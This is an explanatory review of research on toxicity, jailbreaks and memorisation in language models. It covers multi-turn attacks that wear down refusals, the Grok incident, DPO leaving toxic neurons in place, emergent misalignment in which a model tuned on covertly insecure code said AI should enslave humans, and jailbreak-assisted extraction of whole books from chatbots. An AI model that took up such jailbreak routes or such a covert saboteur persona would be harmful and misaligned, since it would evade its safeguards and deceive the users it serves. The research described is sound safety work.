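Most safety training is in English, so a model may behave worse in other languages. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a test of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and ran a sample of it on 62 models. All six multilingual models they compared in more detail were more toxic in the languages with the least available text than in those with the most, but the gap was often small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average toxicity score rose only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the score of bloomz-7b1, an open-weight model, rose from 0.182 to 0.222. None of the 17 languages is truly scarce online, so the test may miss the worst cases.

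Jain and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Toxicity increased with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Their explanation is that toxic text is rare in the training data, and a model needs to be fairly large to learn rare patterns.

#### Long conversations

As Cisco's jailbreak tests showed, a model that refuses a single harmful message may comply over several turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a user kept pressing models that had refused a harmful request, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100 per cent at the start to about 45 per cent by the eleventh turn. In conversations that ran to 101 turns, replies continued to become less safe even though the user's messages generally became safer. The models may have been following the pattern of their own earlier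 replies. The experiment measured harmful replies in general, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't apply to toxic text in particular.

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe research that tested models in long conversations across several languages. Vulnerability rose sharply as the conversations got longer, and single-turn tests in English substantially underestimated that vulnerability.

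### Independent audits of current chatbots

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. In each attempt, another language model played a determined attacker and had up to 20 turns, in English or French, to obtain one of six kinds of harmful content, including material that stirs up hatred, advice on self-harm and help with terrorism. The attacker fully succeeded in 35 per cent of 420 attempts.

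Results varied far more between companies than between languages. Attacks succeeded 67 per cent of the time on the Gemini app, 38 per cent on the ChatGPT app and 5 per cent on Meta AI. They succeeded 2 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers tested without the consumer app. But Meta AI's filter stopped 87 per cent of the conversations, often in reaction to the harmless opening message. Meta AI blocked all 12 attempts to elicit hateful content, and the Claude app refused every time.

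Steel and colleagues repeated most of their tests up to three times. In 27 per cent of cases, one attempt succeeded and another with the same aim failed. Some of this variation came from the attacker, who wrote new messages each time, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested chatbots by imitating ordinary users instead of attackers. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025 covering anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. Out of 100, Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to the news service JNS. A chatbot earned a high score by refusing a hateful request and explaining why, so the scores don't measure how often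 each one produced hateful text. One that gave a bland summary of a hateful article could score badly without adding any abuse of its own. People also disagree about which statements about Zionism are prejudiced, and the scores depend on the ADL's view. But some of the failures are hard to dispute, such as video scripts that repeated a conspiracy theory about Jews and central banks.

### Grok in July 2025

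The best-known recent case of toxic output began with a change by xAI, which ran the chatbot Grok. On 8 July 2025, Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

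xAI, the company that made Grok, blamed an update from the night before. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. These instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company's first response was to delete posts and block hate speech before Grok could publish it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. It later removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

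The failure didn't require an attacker. By xAI's own account, its update caused the change in Grok's behaviour, and everyone on X could see the resulting posts. Users may have provoked some of them, since xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The model's weights hadn't changed, but a model with those weights wrote both the ordinary posts and the hateful ones, so it could already write hateful posts under the wrong instructions. Deshpande and colleagues had shown the same weakness two years earlier with a persona a few words long. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.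 A company therefore needs to retest a chatbot after changing its instructions. A filter on Grok's output might also have stopped many of the posts, and xAI's promise to add such a check suggests that it had no effective one.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Perspective API was the standard tool for measuring toxicity for most of the past decade, and its faults affect much of the evidence. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Perspective scores a short text by itself, without information about who wrote it or to whom. As a result, it relies heavily on individual words, and it both flags harmless text and misses toxic text.

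Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, flags too much text by or about minority groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, a man's plain statement that he was gay scored as toxic. The classifier also over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hate. A model that wrote more often about gay people could therefore get a worse toxicity score even if its text were no more toxic.

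Perspective's errors also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jain and colleagues used Perspective for all 17 languages and found high toxicity in Hindi, so the true level may be higher still. In contrast, Perspective scores German text higher than comparable text in other languages.

#### The same text, a different score

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, usually without telling its users. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of tests. A new model can therefore appear less toxic than an old one only because a later version of the classifier scored it.

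It is also hard to know what a given score means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic. But Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and in most settings the share is far smaller. If a share q of the texts is toxic, a score s corresponds to a probability of roughly:

s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

When half the texts are toxic (q = 0.5), this probability equals the score, s. When only 4 per cent are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 27 per cent. This assumes the scores were accurate on Jigsaw's balanced collection, a generous assumption. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80 per cent of the time.

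Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. An insult past that point does not affect the score. The limit hardly mattered for 20-token continuations, but the chatbot replies in Yan and colleagues' collection averaged more than 1,100 tokens.

#### Hateful text without rude words

A calm paragraph can argue, without any rude words, that an ethnic group secretly controls the banks. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective systematically misses hate that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites similar evidence that conversations written by language models can contain threats and prejudice in neutral-sounding language.

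This matters more for current chatbots than it did for GPT-2, because safety training has made crude abuse less common. In the ADL's audit, the chatbots did worst when summarising documents. Some supplied arguments for hateful theories without giving counterarguments or indicating that the theories were harmful. A low toxicity score for such a summary would reflect only its polite wording.

#### The end of Perspective

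Perspective API's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use its classifier to repeat old measurements or score new models. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with the old one.

The existing replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify was trained on data Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages, while Perspective covered 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model name researchers use in their requests. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard let each research team write its own definition of harmful text, so two teams can use the same classifier and measure different things. Hartmann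 and colleagues recommend human judgements where possible, or an open-weight classifier whose exact version and instructions the researchers publish.

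## Does training against toxicity remove it or only suppress it?

Training against toxicity mostly suppresses it. Models write much less toxic text afterwards, but the parts of the network that produce it usually remain, and a little retraining can bring some of the toxicity back. Developers can also change the training data, the model's activations or the way it chooses words, but these changes usually reduce the model's fluency or knowledge somewhat.

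### What preference training changes inside a model

The best-studied method is DPO, which here uses pairs of continuations of the same sentence, one polite and one toxic. Let p be the probability that the model gives a continuation, and p₀ the probability it gave before training. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(p(polite) / p₀(polite)) − log(p(toxic) / p₀(toxic))])

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss depends only on probability ratios, so cutting the toxic continuation's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the loss as much as cutting it from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. The formula doesn't require the model to lose the ability to write the toxic version.

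Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million weights. They first trained a probe on about 500,000 online comments to find a toxic direction in the model's activations. The probe classified 94 per cent of new comments correctly. They then looked for the parts of the model that push its activations in the toxic direction.

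Many of a model's weights belong to layers that add together the contributions of thousands of small units, called neurons. If x is the list of activations entering such a layer, the layer's output is:

Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ determines when neuron i switches on, and vᵢ determines what it contributes, such as making swear words more likely. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. So if kᵢ · x is 3, the neuron contributes about three times vᵢ, and if it is −3, the neuron contributes almost nothing. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons whose contributions pointed most strongly in the toxic direction. Some promoted swearing, and others promoted contempt or sexual language.

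After DPO, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

But the toxic neurons were still there, and their weights had hardly changed. Instead, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations x, which no longer switched the toxic neurons on. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions of the network. They suggest this happens because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which favours small changes that avoid activating the toxic neurons over large changes that remove them. To check their explanation, they reactivated the toxic neurons without any further training. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly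 above where it began, and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

### A challenge to the explanation

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO leaves the toxic abilities in place but argue that a few toxic neurons can't explain most of its effect. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels those neurons had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 16.5 per cent in Mistral 7B, but only about 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

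The rest of the improvement came from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, so their effects largely cancelled out and the improvement was the difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could expose them. This is an inference from how DPO distributes its changes, but it fits the finding that safety training in general is shallow.

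Their results also suggest that DPO can degrade a model more than the first experiment suggested. They report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the changes look small. Perplexity itself rose only from about 22 to 23 in GPT-2 medium, but it roughly doubled in Llama, from about 7 to 15, while Llama's toxicity score fell from 0.50 to 0.24. However, the overlap between Llama's continuations and real Wikipedia text barely changed, so it isn't clear how much worse a reader would find its writing.

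*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that toxicity could still be detected in the activations after training. Three versions of DPO reduced the rate of toxic outputs from 23 per cent to between 11 and 15 per cent. After training with the two versions that used probes to choose the preferred answers, probes could still distinguish toxic from harmless text almost perfectly. A model needs some internal sign of toxicity to recognise abuse in a user's message, so this is not necessarily a fault.

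### Trying to erase it

Toxicity seems harder to remove from a model than a set of facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method built for removing knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity extending across many layers.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents REPO, a method designed to remove the internal difference between toxic and harmless text. A small classifier learns to predict from the activations at each token whether they come from a toxic continuation, while the language model is trained to make the classifier fail. A second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. Without it, the model could defeat the classifier by making all its activations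 meaningless.

The researchers then briefly retrained the detoxified models on a few toxic examples to see how much toxicity returned. The table gives average scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Method | Original | After detoxification | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
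| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

In GPT-2 medium, retraining undid 46 per cent of DPO's improvement and 29 per cent of REPO's. In Gemma, it undid 25 and 15 per cent. REPO's improvement lasted better, but REPO can't have erased all the toxicity, because retraining on a few examples restored part of it. An automated search for prompts raised the toxicity of the DPO version of GPT-2 medium to 0.660, well above the original model's, but left the REPO version almost unchanged. The same attack had little effect on either version of Gemma.

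REPO also did little harm to the models' general performance. Perplexity in the smallest model rose only from 28.0 to 28.2, and Gemma's score on a general knowledge test didn't fall. But Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested only base models with at most about two billion weights, and nobody has shown that the method works on a modern chatbot.

### Intervening while the model writes

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the activations as the model writes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, collected toxic continuations and identified the words that contributed most to their scores. They then calculated which directions in the final layer had the greatest influence on the model's choice of those words. Together these directions form a toxic subspace. If h is the list of activations and Ph is the part of it that lies in this subspace,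 the method replaces h with:

h − βPh

Suppose the activations h are (3, 4), the toxic subspace is the first coordinate, and β is 0.5. The new activations are (1.5, 4), so the toxic part shrinks by half and the rest stays the same. This method reduced toxicity by 38 per cent in the base version of Mistral 7B and by 34 per cent in a version with supervised fine-tuning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, instead look for and adjust attention heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that toxic text appears when the head is active in a certain way and disappears when it isn't. Because abuse takes many forms, they also vary the adjustment according to which known examples the current text most resembles. At best, their method reduced toxicity by 5.34 per cent more than competing methods, a modest gain.

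Stronger steering reduces toxicity further but damages the writing more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured this in a model with one billion weights. Weak steering cut the model's toxicity score from 31 to 25 out of 100 and hardly changed its perplexity. Strong steering cut the score to 13 but raised perplexity from about 13 to 18.

Decoding methods change the choice of words more directly. Usually a second model or a classifier estimates which tokens lead towards toxic text, and the system lowers their scores before applying the softmax. Subtracting 2 from a token's score divides its odds by about 7. The developer doesn't have to retrain the main model, but the extra checks slow down every answer, and large penalties can make the text less fluent.

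Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, alter the numbers that represent the prompt rather than the token scores. Their method makes small random changes to these numbers, scores the resulting continuations for toxicity, and shifts the numbers in the direction that lowers the score. It usually takes fewer than four steps and stops once the score is below 0.5. In most of their tests, this gave the best balance of toxicity and fluency. But the method needs several trial continuations for each answer, and it accepts any change that lowers a classifier's score, so it will miss any toxicity the classifier misses.

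It is unclear how well these percentages apply to current products. Singh and colleagues tested models with at most seven billion weights. Saglam and Kalogerias used models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights and chose ones without safety training because they produce toxic text more readily. A chatbot that seldom writes toxic text has less room to improve, and the toxic text it still writes may be politely worded, which these methods don't target.

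### Should developers remove toxic text from the training data?

Filtering the training data seems the most direct remedy, because a model can't copy abuse it wasn't trained on. Developers still do this; the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove sexual and other unwanted content before pre-training.

Filtering toxic text out of the training data reduces toxic output but also weakens some of the model's other abilities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained on differently filtered versions of the same web text. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at recognising it. A filter that removed 24 per cent of the data lowered average performance on question answering by 2 per cent, and one that removed 39 per cent lowered it by 2.7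 per cent. The loss probably wasn't due only to having less data, because filters that removed low-quality text improved the results even when they took out more than half of the data. Toxicity filters therefore probably remove some useful text. Books, for example, scored high on both quality and toxicity.

#### The case for keeping some

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to control later. They trained models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then applied the usual methods for reducing toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on RealToxicityPrompts.

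| Later treatment | Trained on clean data | Trained with 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before treatment, the model that had seen toxic text in training was much more toxic than the model that hadn't, but it was less toxic after every treatment. About ten per cent toxic data was the right amount, and beyond that the benefit levelled off or shrank.

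Their explanation concerns how a model stores ideas. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length one, its entanglement is:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares its direction completely with another one. If toxicity overlaps with, say, medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing. In a miniature network, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with toxic data, although more of its attention heads distinguished toxicity especially well.

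The DPO result is the most convincing because both models had almost the same fluency afterwards. Strong steering is a less fair comparison, since it raised perplexity to about 25 in the model trained with toxic data but only 18 in the model trained on clean data. DPO also did surprisingly little for the clean-data model. It was run on a general collection of preferred answers, whereas Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score with pairs made specifically to reduce toxicity. Better training pairs might narrow the gap between the two models.

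#### Does the improvement last?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether suppressed behaviour stays suppressed, which is a separate question from how easily it can be suppressed. After safety training brought attack success close to zero in models with 1.7 billion weights, they trained the models further on school maths problems. They measured help with harmful requests, not toxicity scores, so their results are only indirect evidence in this dispute.

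After the maths training, the model that had seen unfiltered web text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and a model that had seen only the safest text complied with 43.8 per cent. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful text reduced the rate to 33.6 per cent. One rewrite turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding examples of refusals lowered the rate to 25.1 per cent, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 per cent. With labels on harmful passages and a decoding method that steered away from them, it fell to 8.4 per cent.

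*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety interventions worked better when they began at the start of pre-training or a fifth of the way through.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, also rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. A language model produces several polite versions, while a small model trained on hate speech indicates which words to avoid. The system then picks the version that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text reduced its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 42 to 18 per cent. But the researchers only fine-tuned existing models, of up to seven billion weights, which had already seen plenty of ordinary web abuse during pre-training.

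#### Why filtering works better for facts

Filtering training data has worked well against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers filtered out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, on about 300 million tokens, meant to restore that knowledge. The same researchers found that filtering out generally harmful text, as Maini and colleagues had done, gave no consistent protection against retraining.

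They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A method for growing a pathogen consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. But insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a filtered model still learns insulting words and what contempt is from sources such as novels and news reports.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports this distinction. Removing individual medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, apparently because the model could distinguish material it had trained on from material it hadn't. Filtering individual tokens doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones.

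The two sides are partly talking about different products. Filtering out toxic text makes sense for a base model that people will use as it is, but for a chatbot that will get a lot more training, the evidence favours keeping some of that text, preferably rewritten or labelled. This evidence comes from models with one or two billion weights, and the best proportion of toxic text could be quite different in a large model.

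### Emergent misalignment

Retraining can make a model hostile even when the new data contains no abuse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

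In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become hostile. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the hostility. The model that did become hostile seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would secretly sabotage someone's work, and such a character is unpleasant in other ways too.

OpenAI found evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared these features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The one most closely tied to the change was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model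 misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so the fine-tuning can't have worked only by removing earlier suppression. It seems to have brought out a persona that the model had already learned in pre-training, much as a short persona prompt did in Deshpande and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT.

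A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model, even when they were unrelated to the original bad data. But a model that changes this easily can probably change back, and its good behaviour after the repair doesn't show that the toxic persona is gone.

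## How much of its training data can a model be made to repeat?

Models don't retain most of their training text well enough for anyone to recover it, but researchers have extracted a few famous books almost in full from commercial chatbots. How much text someone can extract depends on the text, the model and how hard they try. There is far more evidence about books and web pages than about private information.

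### Testing with known text, and searching without it

In the standard extraction test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage, and the model must reproduce the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that both academic researchers and AI companies use this test. It works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a fragment of text instead of continuing it. A chatbot may therefore score low even on passages it has memorised.

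Anyone who runs this test must already have the text. An outsider looking for unknown training text has no prefix to start from and can't easily tell a real passage from an invented one, such as a convincing name and phone number that belong to nobody. Researchers without access to a company's training data check the output by searching for it in a large collection of web text, or in a book that the company probably used. Tests with known text show what a model could reveal to someone who knows how a passage begins, which is usually more than a stranger would find.

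The length of the suffix matters because small doubts about each token compound. If p is the chance of producing the whole suffix in one try, the number of tries needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success is:

n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − p)

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, p is about 0.5 per cent and n is about 450, which takes little compute. At a probability of 0.5 per token, p is about 1 in 10¹⁵, and someone making a thousand tries a second would need about 80,000 years. Sampling will therefore not reveal the whole passage, even though a model that gives every correct token a 50 per cent chance has memorised it quite well.

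In real text, token probabilities are uneven, and one very unlikely token can make a suffix as hard to extract as many slightly doubtful ones can. A 50-token suffix with 49 certain tokens and one that has a probability of 0.005 is about as hard to extract as one in which every token has a probability of 0.9.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A capable model can repeat text that was not in its training data if the text is in its prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model did equally well on both, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

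A published method has the same flaw. It searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. By this measure, Llama 2 13B had memorised a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It had also memorised something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

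Cooper and colleagues therefore require a matched comparison. The tester runs the same procedure on training text and on similar text that the model can't have seen, and claims memorisation only when the training text scores higher than predictability can explain. If N unseen passages serve as controls, the test calculates this for each training passage:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

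Suppose four of 999 controls score as high as the training passage. The result is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A tester would count the passage as memorised if the accepted false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, but not if it were 0.1 per cent.

The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the 2024 passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be guesswork. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only match among the 2024 passages was text that the model had probably seen.

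When the researchers used exact probabilities and held false alarms to about 0.1 per cent, they found memorisation in 2.64 per cent of passages with the 50-token test and only 1.06 per cent with the 10-token test. The shorter test seems to find ten times as much memorisation, which is misleading because short suffixes are so easy to guess that a passage has to score extremely high to stand out.

Good controls can be hard to find, because new documents quote old ones and some authors are dead. Most models have almost certainly been trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, but there can be no new ones by him to compare them with. A tester can use other detective stories instead, but this weakens the claim.

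### What the weights of open models contain

With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate the probability of a passage directly, without sampling. Cooper and colleagues did this for four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, moving through each one in overlapping windows. They matched each book with a recent one by the same author and removed any old text that the newer book quoted. A passage from the older book counted as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than every remaining passage in the newer book.

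By this measure the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But the probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at the upper end, someone sampling a thousand times a second would probably need several times the age of the universe to see a passage with that probability once.

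The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it is memorised and someone could obtain it in a realistic number of tries. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable. So a model can have memorised two-thirds of a novel while people can extract only an eighth of it. Even that eighth assumes that someone who already has the book supplies the real text before each passage.

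#### Near copies

A page with one comma moved is still a copy for most purposes, but the standard test would count it as a failure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count any continuation that someone could turn into the real suffix by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens. The probability of extraction is then a sum:

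p(near copy) = Σ p(v | prefix), over every v within five edits of the suffix

Nobody can calculate this sum in full, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens in a 50-token suffix. The researchers follow the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the suffix, which gives a minimum for the full sum.

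Given the start of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the rest exactly. Its most likely continuation, at 14.8 per cent, was a near copy, so a test for exact copies using greedy sampling would have found no extraction. Exact and near copies together had a probability of at least 71.6 per cent.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the test used. This table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B.

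| What counts as success | Exact copies only | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching continuations have a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, for the same model and the same text. Rates for passages written after the model's training stayed near zero on every version of the test, so the looser definition doesn't seem to be counting coincidental matches.

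Near copies matter more in larger models. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 4,324 in the largest, which has ten times as many weights. Of those 4,324, 1,606 counted only because of near copies. Most of the 1,606 could not have appeared exactly, because top-k sampling had ruled out a token they needed. The differences from the original text were often trivial, such as a space beside a dash.

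### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first well-known attack of this kind came in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. GPT-2 is a base model, so it had not been trained to withhold them.

ChatGPT did have such training, and many people assumed it would be safer. In 2023, a team led by Nasr used a jailbreak to extract more than 10,000 distinct training passages from the version based on GPT-3.5, for about $200. The team didn't have OpenAI's training data, so it counted only output that matched at least 50 consecutive tokens in a large collection of web text. Ahmed and colleagues report that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, and describe the weakness as one of earlier versions of ChatGPT. As with toxic text, the later training had made the model less likely to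 repeat what it had memorised but had not removed it.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether long copyrighted works could also be extracted from commercial models. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied only a short opening from each book, and the model generated all the later text. The researchers used an automated jailbreak on Claude and GPT-4.1, which refused at first, but didn't need one for Gemini or Grok.

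They scored the results by near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching passages / words in the book

A matching passage could contain small gaps, but the researchers counted only the words that matched and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 of them. They counted each part of the book at most once, and only if it appeared in the right order. If a book has 80,000 words and the output contains two passages with 5,000 and 3,000 matching words, the recall is 10 per cent. This method may miss some copying, but it is unlikely to count coincidental matches.

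This table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the search for a jailbreak.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | no | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | no | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | yes | $1.37 |

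These are among the most extreme results. Claude also produced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The method failed on all four models for the romance novel *The Duchess War* and for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because none of the models could have seen it.

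A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers adjusted their method separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly reported the best single run. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter of the books and retried after refusals. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised them, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary novels that few people have read.

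A model's output may raise legal concerns even when it doesn't copy a book word for word. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was zero, but its output kept the book's characters and followed parts of its plot. Ahmed and colleagues point out that copyright can cover more than exact wording, though they didn't measure this kind of imitation.

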